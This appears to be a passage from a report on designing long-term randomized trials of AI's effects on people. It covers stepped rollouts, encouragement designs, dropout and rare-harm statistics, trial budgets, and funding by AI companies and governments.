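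Large employers can provide sizeable comparison groups while a tool is new. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomized trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which found an average productivity gain of 26%, concentrated among junior developers. But such comparison groups may not last long. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks one set of developers over 28 months. Most were not using AI at the start, but the company later mandated it, and AI tools eventually wrote most of their code. The researchers can use records of when each developer adopted AI to compare their work before and after. By the end, though, there were probably too few developers working without AI to form a comparison group.

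Good records also help researchers find AI use in the comparison group. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, points out that some earlier researchers inferred AI use from indirect signs, such as configuration files. Developers who used AI without leaving such signs could have ended up in the comparison group.

*Stepped introduction*, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, is a phased rollout that researchers plan as an experiment. Everyone starts without the system, and chance decides when each group gets it. The schedule below is for a year-long study of four offices:

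| Office | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |
| D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |

Researchers measure all four offices every three months, and Office D gets the system when the year ends. Participants may accept this schedule more readily than a year-long ban because most of them wait less than a year. But the comparison gets weaker with time. After three months of use, the researchers can compare Office A with three offices that still have no AI. After nine months, they can compare it only with Office D, so they have to estimate any effect that takes nine months to appear from two offices. With $K$ groups starting $d$ months apart, the longest exposure that researchers can compare with a group still waiting is $(K-1)d$ months, or nine months here.

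The analysis has to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the year, usually by assuming that those changes were the same in every office. It also has to allow the effect to depend on how long people have used the system. Assuming a constant effect would mix Office A's ninth month with Office C's third, and could badly misjudge a harm that develops slowly. Spillover is also a risk, especially if staff move between offices or work on shared projects.

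### Encouragement designs

Researchers can also randomize something that makes people more likely to use AI, while leaving everyone free to choose. In an *encouragement design*:

1. Researchers recruit people whether or not they already use the system.
2. They randomly offer half of them encouragement, such as a free subscription or training.
3. They measure how many people in each half use the system.
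4. They compare the average outcomes of the two halves, counting everyone as assigned.
5. They divide that difference by the difference in use, as in the complier formula.

Suppose 80% of the encouraged half use a writing assistant and 60% of the other half do, and the encouraged half score 1 point lower on an unaided test. The estimated effect of use is a loss of $1/(0.8-0.6) = 5$ points. This estimate applies only to the people who used the assistant because they were encouraged to. The study doesn't show how the assistant affects people who would have used it anyway, who may well include the heaviest users.

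The complier formula requires that the encouragement affect the outcome only through use of the assistant, so training that also taught people to write better would be unsuitable. If use differs by 20 percentage points between the groups, the measured effect shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the study needs about 25 times as many participants as a trial with perfect compliance to estimate the effect equally well.

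An encouragement design needs no untreated group, so it can continue after most people have started using AI, but only while the encouragement still affects how many people use it. If use in the half that was not encouraged rises to 75% after six months, the two halves differ by only 5 percentage points, and the study has little chance of detecting an effect that appears later. Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers could encourage people to use it less, for example by paying them to keep within a daily limit. They would then be estimating the effect of reducing use, which could take time to appear, as it could in a deactivation experiment.

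### Keeping people to their assigned groups

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested several ways to limit contamination. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network or monitor the comparison group's AI use. These measures work best in a laboratory, where staff can also see whether anyone takes out a phone. In a six-month study at home, a participant with a restricted laptop can still use AI on another device. To limit spillover, researchers can recruit people who don't know each other or schedule the groups at different times.

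Some interviewees proposed an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Their answers should be more honest than those of people whose payment depends on compliance. Zhao and colleagues paid the two-week group an $80 bonus for complying, which gave participants a strong reason to avoid AI but also a reason to hide any lapse. Paying participants for the final survey regardless of their answers would reduce that problem.

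The interviewees suggested excluding participants who broke the rules, but this can undo the benefit of random assignment. The people in the comparison group who turned to a chatbot may have been the loneliest. If so, removing them would make the comparison group look less lonely and the chatbot look more harmful. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and use participants' admissions of rule-breaking to estimate how much contamination occurred.

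Better pay can persuade people to join and to put up with the inconvenience. METR is considering higher pay together with shorter, more intensive experiments, which might improve compliance but would give slow effects less time to appear. It is also considering giving developers fixed tasks, so they can't withhold the ones they would rather do with AI. It might instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which could measure effects that build up in a person. But METR expects this design to put off even more of the developers who rely on AI, and to be worse at detecting effects on productivity. Paskov and colleagues note that rewards for good performance can make an experiment more realistic but also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

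## Dropout, sample size and rare harms

People who join a trial and keep to their assigned group may still leave before it ends, and more of them leave in longer trials. A long trial can also need more people than a short one to detect the same harm.

### How many people a trial needs

A *standardized effect*, $d$, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and chatbot users score 1 point higher than the comparison group, $d$ is 0.2. A trial's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when there is a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

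$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. That is about 390 people per group for $d = 0.2$ and 1,570 for $d = 0.1$. If 40% leave, researchers have to start with $1{,}570/0.6$, or about 2,620 per group, to finish with 1,570.

A trial can need more participants the longer it runs. For example, a chatbot might raise loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, but only while people are using it. In the first month, everyone in the chatbot group uses it, and 390 people per group are enough to detect the effect. By the twelfth month, half have stopped using it, so the average difference between the groups is only 0.1 standard deviations and the trial needs 1,570 people per group. If 40% of participants also leave the trial, it needs to enroll 2,620 per group, nearly seven times as many as in the first month.

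Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for each person's score at the start. If $r$ is the correlation between first and last scores, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by $1 - r^2$. If $r$ is 0.8, a required sample of 1,570 falls to about 570. But people's circumstances change, so first scores usually predict last scores less well as time passes. If $r$ is only 0.5 after a year, the required sample is about 1,180.

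*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the field has no benchmark. At its 0.5% threshold for novel claims, a trial planned for $d = 0.3$ would need about 300 people per group. This seems too few for the social effects of chatbots. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break from AI changed loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Without adjustment for starting scores, a trial with 300 people per group would have only about a 6% chance of detecting an effect that small at the 0.5% threshold. According to the same guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between subgroups needs about four times the sample. Researchers would need about 6,300 people per group, even at the 5% threshold, to learn whether a harm was 0.1 standard deviations greater in the lonelier half of participants.

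### Dropout in chatbot trials

The last column of this table gives the smallest effect that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated from the formula above by assuming that the people who finished were split equally between two groups.

| Trial | Length | Started | Finished | Lost | Smallest detectable $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days | 625 | 500 | 20% | 0.25 |
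| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | 183 | 155 | 15% | 0.45 |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 2,539 | 981 | 61% | 0.22 (between two of the three ways of talking) |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they don't account for starting scores and repeated surveys. Zhao and colleagues used both, which helps explain why an effect of 0.10 was statistically significant even though they had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3.

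The 61% loss in Fang and colleagues' trial includes people the researchers excluded. They removed anyone who missed the daily task three days running, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, or didn't complete a weekly survey within 72 hours. Rules like these exclude many more people in a longer trial. If each participant has a 98% chance of satisfying them each week, about 92% will remain after four weeks but only 35% after a year. The rules may also exclude some of the people a safety study most needs, such as someone who stopped talking to the chatbot because it upset them.

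Early dropout is a poor guide to dropout over a year. Guingrich and Graziano lost 12 people in the first week, 13 in the second and 3 in the third. If participants had kept leaving at the average weekly rate, about 6% would have remained after a year, compared with about a third at the third week's rate. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants from persuasion experiments that lasted a single conversation.

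People who stop using a chatbot can still remain in the study. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study with two surveys, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots by then. The researchers kept them in the main analysis and counted their chatbot use as zero. Randomized trials should likewise keep surveying people who quit, because the intent-to-treat effect includes them.

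### Why unequal dropout does more damage

If the same kinds of people drop out of both groups in equal numbers, the trial becomes less precise, but the comparison between those who remain is still fair. If one group loses more people, the assignment has probably influenced who stayed, and groups that were alike at the start may now differ.

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74% of those who gave it up for one day. Money may explain much of the gap, because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. The system being tested can also make people drop out. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Of the 18 participants who didn't finish, half had their last conversation with a version that showed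 no empathy and 17% with the most empathetic version. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the bias depends on who leaves. Suppose the weakest members of a comparison group drop out because the tasks are too hard without AI. The remaining members are more skilled on average, so if AI helps people do the tasks, it will look less helpful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines* gives this example but concludes that the dropout inflates the apparent effect of AI. Its advice to track dropout by group and treat a difference as a possible sign of harm is still sound.

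Dropout can hide a harm. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people a companion chatbot and compare them with 1,000 people who do not have one. After a year, 700 people remain in the chatbot group, 70 of them (10%) depressed, and 800 remain in the comparison group, 64 of them (8%) depressed. The measured difference is 2 percentage points. But if 80 of the 300 people who stopped answering surveys in the chatbot group had also become depressed, the rate in the full group was 15%. If the rate in the full comparison group was still 8%, the chatbot raised depression by 7 percentage points.

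Researchers often deal with missing answers by assuming that they are *missing at random*. This means that among people with the same recorded characteristics and earlier answers, those who left would have had the same outcomes, on average, as those who stayed. One method based on this assumption gives more weight to participants who resemble the missing ones, so that someone who had a one-in-four chance of returning counts four times. Costello, Rabb and colleagues used such weights in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), when they resurveyed people one to two months after a conversation with a model. In one of their two experiments, they had found some evidence that whether people returned was related to the conversation they had been assigned and their beliefs afterwards. Zhao and colleagues also tried weighting and got results similar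 to those of their main analysis. Weights can't correct for something nobody recorded, such as a depression that began after the last survey a person answered.

### Bounds on what the missing people might show

Researchers can instead calculate how far the missing people could change the result. In the invented trial, 300 people are missing from the chatbot group and 200 from the comparison group. If nobody missing from the chatbot group is depressed and everyone missing from the comparison group is, the rates would be 7% and 26.4%, and the chatbot would appear to lower depression by 19.4 points. If the reverse is true, the rates would be 37% and 6.4%, and the chatbot would appear to raise depression by 30.6 points. This range is 50 points wide because 30% of one group and 20% of the other are missing, and it would be just as wide with a million people per group if the same shares were missing.

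The economist David Lee published a way to get narrower bounds in 2009. His method assumes that assignment affects staying in only one direction. Here that would mean that everyone who stayed with the chatbot would also have stayed without it. The 800 people left in the comparison group would then consist of about 700 who would have stayed either way and about 100 who would have left if they had been given the chatbot. Nobody knows which 100, so the researchers work out the two most extreme possibilities:

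1. Remove 100 people who include all 64 with depression. The comparison group's rate becomes 0%, and the difference is 10 points.
2. Remove 100 people without depression. The rate becomes 64 out of 700, or 9.1%, and the difference is 0.9 points.

The bounds are now +0.9 and +10. Both are above zero, but chance could move the lower one by about 3 points, so the trial still wouldn't establish a harm.

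The one-direction assumption is doubtful for companion chatbots. A chatbot might bore some people into leaving the study while making others, perhaps the loneliest, more likely to stay. Lee's bounds also apply only to people who would have stayed in either group, so they exclude people who left because of the chatbot, who may have fared worst.

Dropout can leave wide bounds on a result even when a study takes only one sitting. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), people read briefing pages and then rated claims. Of 840 participants, 91 left early, most of them during the briefing. One of the two main comparisons gave a difference of 0.23. Lee bounds, which account for dropout, ran from 0.05 to 0.43, and allowing for chance as well widened the range to between −0.28 and 0.76. Comparing people within demographic groups could have tightened the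 bounds, but 86 of the 91 had withdrawn through the recruitment platform Prolific, which hides the demographics of people who leave. Researchers can avoid this by collecting background information themselves before they assign anyone to a group.

### Harms too rare to see

When a harm strikes very few users, a trial may not see a single case. If each person has probability $p$ of suffering it, the chance of no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, the 95% upper limit:

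$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial of 300 people without a single psychiatric crisis therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 100. For a harm that affects one user in 1,000 each year, researchers would need about 3,000 *person-years* (such as 3,000 people for a year) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the risk were constant from the first day, following 39,000 people for four weeks would give the same chance.

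Fang and colleagues monitored participants' daily use of ChatGPT for signs of extreme use and found none. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The 981 people who finished contributed about 75 person-years, so if the risk was constant, up to 4% of such users a year could still develop extreme use. The four trials of chatbots' social effects described earlier total only about 320 person-years, including participants who had no chatbot. Even if none of those participants had suffered a psychiatric crisis, the upper limit on the yearly rate would have been nearly one in 100. The year-long trial of Rosie would have added about 200 person-years of chatbot use if half its 400 participants had the app and none of them dropped out.

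Dropout matters even more for rare harms. A person in a psychiatric crisis may well stop answering surveys. If researchers follow 980 people without seeing a crisis and lose touch with 20, the true rate among the full 1,000 could be anything from zero to 2%.

Seeing a case also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some people have psychiatric crises without using one. If the rate is one in 1,000 a year without a chatbot and two in 1,000 with one, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. No trial in this field is close to that size, so reports of individual cases and the records of AI companies and health services are more likely to reveal such a harm first.

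### Surveys, observation and software upkeep

Long and colleagues organised a workshop on longitudinal studies at UIST 2025, a conference on user-interface research. In their proposal, they list obstacles that have held such studies back: bug fixes, recruitment, retention, the choice of measures and the difficulty of studying people without constantly observing them. They also say researchers need to balance frequent check-ins against the burden on participants, and detailed logging against participants' privacy. They don't estimate how often these problems end a study, but the chatbot trials give an idea of the work involved.

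Guingrich and Graziano's participants took a screenshot at the beginning and end of each day's session, and a researcher checked each one within 12 hours of submission. That makes 42 screenshots per person over 21 days, and it would be 730 over a year. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to complete five surveys and eleven short daily questionnaires in about three weeks, and another survey two weeks later.

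Repeated measurement can cause an *observer effect*, in which people behave differently because researchers are watching or questioning them. For example, a weekly questionnaire about loneliness might prompt someone to call a friend. Random assignment prevents this from biasing the comparison only if the questions affect both groups equally. If they mostly prompt people without a chatbot to call friends, the trial will exaggerate the harm to chatbot users. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, both groups reported less problematic AI use than before, including the people who had given up AI for only a day. The short break might explain that group's change, but so might several weeks of questions about their AI use.

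Guingrich and Graziano waited until the final interview to ask participants for permission to collect their chatbot conversations, because people who expected someone to read their conversations might have talked differently. Asking late helps keep behaviour natural, but some people may refuse. Researchers could also measure the observer effect directly by randomly assigning some participants in each group to complete only the first and last surveys.

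A year-long version of Zhao and colleagues' trial would also need someone to maintain its browser extension, adding new AI services to the block list and repairing the extension whenever a change to ChatGPT or the browser broke it. An unnoticed fault could make it look as if participants had stopped using AI.

### Remedies and their costs

Fewer and shorter surveys should keep more people in a study. Zhao and colleagues limited their two interim surveys to the main outcomes. But fewer surveys give less detail about timing. With a survey every three months, researchers can't tell in which month a harm began, and may miss one that began and ended between surveys.

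Passive logging, in which software records use automatically, takes almost no effort from participants. It can show that someone talks to a chatbot at three in the morning but not whether they are lonely. Some people also decline to be logged. Of the 442 people who answered Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, 326 shared their ChatGPT usage records. Participants can still drop out, too. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on a social media platform, the treatment affected how many users left, and anyone who left stopped producing data.

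Payments that rise over time give people a reason to stay for the later surveys, which a long study needs most. Guingrich and Graziano paid a weekly bonus of $5 to $10, depending on how many days people did their task, but the bonus was no higher in the third week than in the first. In a safety study it would be better to pay for completed surveys than for use, so that nobody keeps using a chatbot that is making them worse for the money. Both groups should be able to earn the same amount. Researchers could also set aside part of the budget to track down a random sample of the people who leave and pay them well for a five-minute interview. If most of those approached agreed, fifty such interviews would show more about the people who left than any statistical adjustment.

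Recruiting people at high risk makes rare harms easier to detect. If one person in 100 has a crisis each year, instead of one in 1,000, researchers can expect to see a case within about 300 person-years. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 2,300 people per group instead of 23,500. But the results may not apply to ordinary users, and the researchers take on a greater duty to protect participants.

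Pooled analysis combines the data from several trials. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to make this possible by using consistent measures, reporting averages, standard deviations and group sizes, and sharing anonymised data on individual participants. Pooling works best if researchers agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, though the combined results would still come from different chatbots. It adds participants without making the trials longer, so it helps with rare harms that appear early but not with harms that develop slowly.

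## What a long study costs

The remedies for dropout and small samples cost money. The total is public for one human uplift study, Active Site's eight-week trial of novices in a biology laboratory, which cost $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues call it the largest and longest randomized trial of how much language models help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory.

### What Active Site's $1.9 million paid for

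The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus, using low-risk materials. Nobody taught them how to do the work. They had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

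Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the measure of success. This difference was not significant, and one or two people could have reversed it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit therefore looks unlikely, but the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

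The money did buy unusually good control over the participants. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, lent them laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools and messaging apps. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and only four people in the internet group reported using AI, all occasionally.

The $1.9 million comes to about $12,400 per participant. According to the METR post discussed earlier, whose author helped set up the trial, it also took four people's dedicated work for over a year. Participants were in the laboratory for only eight weeks. The rest of the time went on work such as designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting.

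The post compares this cost with the costs of two biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial falls between them, but researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model for little more than the cost of computing. If LAB-Bench stayed useful for ten models, it would cost $290,000 per model. The post argues that models now beat most such benchmarks within months, after which a good score no longer helps rule out danger. That makes the annual costs more comparable. Even so, the two trials a year that the post proposes would cost $3.8 million at the price of the first. Later trials should be cheaper because researchers can reuse much of the design.

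### Costs that grow with participants and months

Some of a trial's costs are fixed, such as designing the study, getting ethics approval and piloting the tasks. Others, including recruitment and equipment, grow with the number of participants. The cost of each person's time, surveys and access to the model grows with both the number of participants and the number of months. Staff costs also rise with the trial's length, since someone has to supervise it, but usually less than proportionally.

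Hong and colleagues don't give the hourly rate they paid. In 2026, Active Site's advert *Summer Humanities Fellow* offered participants in another eight-week study $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. At those rates, participants' pay in the 2025 trial would have been between $630,000 and $960,000, or a third to a half of the total. Running the trial for a year on the same schedule would have cost about $4.1 million in hourly pay alone.

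A short study avoids most of this expense. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)*, an advert for participants in a study with an AI company, offered a higher hourly rate than Active Site, but for only 16 hours over two days. That is $640 per person, compared with about $4,100, before any bonus, for eight weeks at Active Site's rate.

Longer trials also limit who can take part. Active Site's sessions filled half of every weekday from late June to late August, when many students are free. A six-month version would continue into term time, so the researchers would have to recruit different people or let participants come less often.

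### A budget for one month and for twelve

A study of ordinary chatbot use can cost much less per person because participants use the chatbot in their own time. Here is an invented budget for a trial that compares two versions of a chatbot among 2,000 people:

| Cost | One month | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Recruitment, at $20 a person | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Monthly surveys, at $15 a person | $30,000 | $360,000 |
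| Model access, at $10 a person per month | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| **Total** | **$690,000** | **$1,840,000** |

The longer trial lasts twelve times as long but costs only 2.7 times as much. In general, for $n$ participants and $m$ months, the cost is

$$C = F + mS + nR + nm(Q + A),$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost, $S$ the staff cost of each month, $R$ the cost of recruiting one person, $Q$ the cost of one survey and $A$ the cost of a month's access for one person. Running the trial for longer doesn't increase $F$ or $nR$, which together make up most of the cost of a one-month study.

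In this example, each additional month costs about $105,000, which looks like good value. A team with $1.84 million could instead run two one-month trials and have $460,000 left over. It would get results sooner and could test a newer model in the second trial, but neither trial would be long enough to detect a harm that takes six months to appear.

One of the two assumptions behind the ratio of 2.7 is that both trials need the same number of people. In the earlier example of dropout and falling use, a one-month trial needed 390 people per group and a twelve-month trial needed 2,620. At the prices in the table, if people left at a steady rate, the one-month trial would cost about $640,000 and the year-long one about $2.6 million, or four times as much.

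The other assumption is that researchers don't pay people to use the chatbot. Paying all 2,000 participants for an hour a week at Active Site's rate would add $2.7 million over the year. The year-long trial would then cost about $4.6 million, five times as much as a one-month trial at the same hourly rate.

### The cost of following children for ten years

Public funders pay for much longer studies. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study began in 2015 and follows 11,750 American children for at least ten years from the age of nine or ten. NIH's *Landmark study of adolescent brain development renews for additional seven years* (2020) reports nearly $290 million in new funding for those seven years, or about $3,500 per child per year. The hypothetical year-long trial costs $920 per person, but it needs only surveys and access to a chatbot, whereas the ABCD study includes brain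 imaging.

Most of the ABCD money seems to have gone to costs that grow with the size of the study. UC San Diego's *Landmark ABCD Study of Adolescent Brain Renewed for Seven Years* reports that the university received just over $60 million. The university runs the study's central components, though its awards may have covered other work too. VCU News' *VCU among 21 sites renewed for largest adolescent brain development study* reports that Virginia Commonwealth University, one of the 21 research sites, received nearly $11 million. If the other sites received similar amounts, about three-quarters of the renewal paid for work at individual sites.

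Researchers have used the data to study many questions, which spreads the cost. By May 2026, the study had led to more than 1,700 research articles, according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026). A long-running panel of AI users could also serve many research teams, who could run randomized trials among its members without recruiting a new sample each time. The ABCD study observes children without assigning them to different treatments, so its cost doesn't include keeping a comparison group untreated.

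### Whether money or staff is the main barrier

The METR post argues that the main barrier to more randomized trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially excellent operations people, and that cost matters less than people might assume. It gives examples of work that will still need a strong team, such as teaching novices to use new models and searching hundreds of pages for places where a model gave bad advice. The author has first-hand experience of this work, but also has an interest in the conclusion, because the post advertises jobs at Active Site.

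The invented budget gives the argument some support. Staff account for 87% of the cost of the one-month trial and 65% of the year-long one. A funder who approved either budget might still have to wait for a team that knows how to do the work. But higher salaries and longer contracts can attract skilled people, and a team that has to look for a new grant after every trial may break up. Active Site seems to think that both money and skilled people are needed. Its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* asks for "sustained commitment and resources" to repeat large experiments and invites funders to get in touch.

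More money would also have helped make the 2025 trial more conclusive. The researchers would have needed about 630 people, 315 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Even with a better operations team, paying the additional participants at the hourly rate advertised in 2026 would have cost about $1.9 million, as much as the whole trial did.

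Giving participants more time might have cost less than recruiting more of them. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need to give participants longer to finish the tasks. If a 16-week trial had raised completion in the internet group to 18.8%, the rate the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, they would have needed only about 280 people in all to detect a doubling of the odds. Paying 280 people for 16 weeks costs slightly less than paying 630 for eight. The saving depends on how many more people would finish, which the researchers could find out with a larger pilot.

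Studies of experts depend even more on money. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study how lawyers use AI but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Hiring more research staff wouldn't have solved that problem. The METR post itself predicts that studies of expert teams will be harder to run than studies of novices, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

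METR cut software developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour for its second trial. METR (2026) thinks the cut was only a secondary reason why developers stayed away. If the second trial's tasks took two hours on average, as in the first, paying the old rate for 800 tasks would have cost $240,000 instead of $80,000.

The difference would be much larger in a study lasting months. If METR assigned 57 developers to work with or without AI for 20 hours a week over six months, it would pay them about $1.5 million at the lower rate and $4.4 million at the higher one. Even the higher rate might not persuade the developers who rely most on AI to go without it for that long.

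The claim that staff matter more than money is most convincing for trials in which participants' time is cheap, such as studies of ordinary people using a chatbot at home. In studies of experts, or of people who must work hundreds of supervised hours, participants' pay can easily exceed the cost of the research team.

### Proposals that would lower the cost

Paskov and colleagues report that research teams repeatedly reinvent methods because they lack shared baselines, tested measurements and experimental platforms. Their interviewees proposed *shared task libraries*, in which several organisations would pool tasks. For a study of emotional dependence, the equivalent would be a tested set of questionnaires and conversation topics. Paskov and colleagues warn that such standards could lead researchers to study whatever is easy to measure.

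Shared materials reduce fixed costs, so they help short studies most. If they saved $200,000 of staff time in the invented budget, the one-month trial would cost 29% less and the year-long trial only 11% less. Long studies also need lower monthly costs, for example through shorter surveys or free access to the model.

Researchers can also test several models in one trial. The METR post says that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants. That is true if participants can use the new model alongside the others, as in Active Site's trial, but then the researchers can't tell which model made a difference. Measuring each model's effect separately requires another group of participants. A third group of 1,000 people would add only $320,000 to the invented year-long trial. In Active Site's trial, a third group of 75 people could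 have cost between $310,000 and $470,000 in pay and bonuses.

One interviewee suggested using AI agents as additional participants in pilot studies. Running an agent through a task many times could expose confusing instructions or an unintended shortcut before the researchers paid anyone to attempt it. But agents may not behave like people, and Paskov and colleagues recommend using them only as an aid to design. Agents probably would not have shown Active Site how few novices would complete the core tasks, because much of the work required physical skill.

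AI could save more time in the analysis. Participants in Active Site's AI group each wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 in total over the trial. A language model could pick out the conversations most likely to contain bad advice, and experts could check those along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample would let the researchers estimate how many mistakes the model had missed.

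More detailed measurements can provide more information from the same participants. Active Site divided its tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These results are less decisive than completion of the core tasks, because someone who gets further may still fail at the end. But recording the steps revealed a pattern that the main result could not show.

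Some long studies would be cheaper still if a company ran them as phased rollouts, as described earlier. The company would already have users and be paying to run the model, so the researchers would mainly need money for surveys and staff. They would also need the company to agree to the study.

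## Who pays, and what gets published

AI companies control the systems that a long study would test, and they also fund some of the research. Governments, foundations and research institutes fund the rest. Their terms affect how long a study can run and whether anyone else sees the results.

### Grants from AI developers

OpenAI has been involved in some of the best-known research on ChatGPT and loneliness. It was a partner in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, and one of its grants helped pay participants in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, where the longer break lasted two weeks. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* describes a companion study at OpenAI that covered 28 days and combined user surveys with an analysis of more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions.

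OpenAI also funds outside researchers. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI asked for datasets, evaluations and scoring rubrics, or practical findings such as slang that safety software might miss when people discuss their mental health. Researchers can produce most of these without following anyone over time.

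UC Riverside (2025) includes part of an opinion article in which scientists call the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company spends a little on research while withholding the data that would make the research useful. They note that the grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, whereas the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. Whatever OpenAI's motives, these grants are too small for a long trial, since even the one-month trial in the invented budget above cost nearly seven times the largest grant.

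OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers more, with $5 million in total and up to $1 million per project. A team that received the maximum and spent the full 10% allowed for overheads would have $900,000 left, enough for about three months of the invented trial. The programme sets no maximum project length, but OpenAI will choose the projects by 13 November 2026 and wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate". That leaves four and a half months at most, and in that time a team studying teenagers would also need ethics approval and, in many cases, parents' consent. A six-month trial could report on recruitment by then but not on its main outcome.

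The timing also left researchers without a comparison group. According to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, three weeks before it opened applications for the grants. The product has a study mode, quiet hours and parental notifications for high-risk conversations, and OpenAI moves users into it if its software predicts that they are under 18. The release was due to reach its last market, Australia, on the day applications opened. If OpenAI had awarded the grants first, researchers could have surveyed teenagers before the release and asked the company to choose at random who got the new version early. Grant-holders will instead study teenagers who already have it.

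In 2025, Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for research on AI's economic effects. Recipients had to share findings within six months of getting the money, so their studies could not include six months of AI use. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reported plans for 20 to 50 of these grants, or at most $2.5 million in total. BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom Anthropic launches program to track AI’s economic fallout* quotes a company representative who said the work "doesn't necessarily have to be peer-reviewed".

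Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million, mostly in grants of $5 million to $30 million, and excludes grants under $1 million. Anthropic says it had found many small grants hard to manage. A $5 million grant would pay for the invented year-long trial more than twice over. The fund invites large randomized trials and mentions "longitudinal pilots" that link changes in education to people's later success at work.

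The fund is for research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects, so a trial of skill loss would suit it better than a trial of emotional dependence on chatbots. Anthropic describes the existing evidence on AI in workplaces as observational and short-term, and wants field experiments on which ways of working with AI build human expertise. An employer could, for example, randomly assign trainees to different ways of using an assistant and test their unaided work every few months.

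### Governments, foundations and research institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, is Britain's main public funder of AI safety research. Its researchers have run human studies, including Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. It has also funded outside teams through its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which C2D3's *AI Safety Institute* describes as seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the initial budget at £4 million, rising to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed.

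The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects that won grants, out of more than 300 applications. Their subjects include AI in judicial decisions, disinformation during security incidents, the privacy risks of software that works out where a photograph was taken, and how automation affects operators' skills. None of the titles mentions following users over time, although a title doesn't fully describe a project's methods. The institute had planned these as exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and intended to invite bids for more substantial work later, so their small size doesn't show that it was unwilling to fund a long trial.

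A later British scheme, the Challenge Fund, has the same £200,000 limit per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's total as £5 million. The UK AI Security Institute directs that money to security problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse, which leaves little for research on loneliness or dependence.

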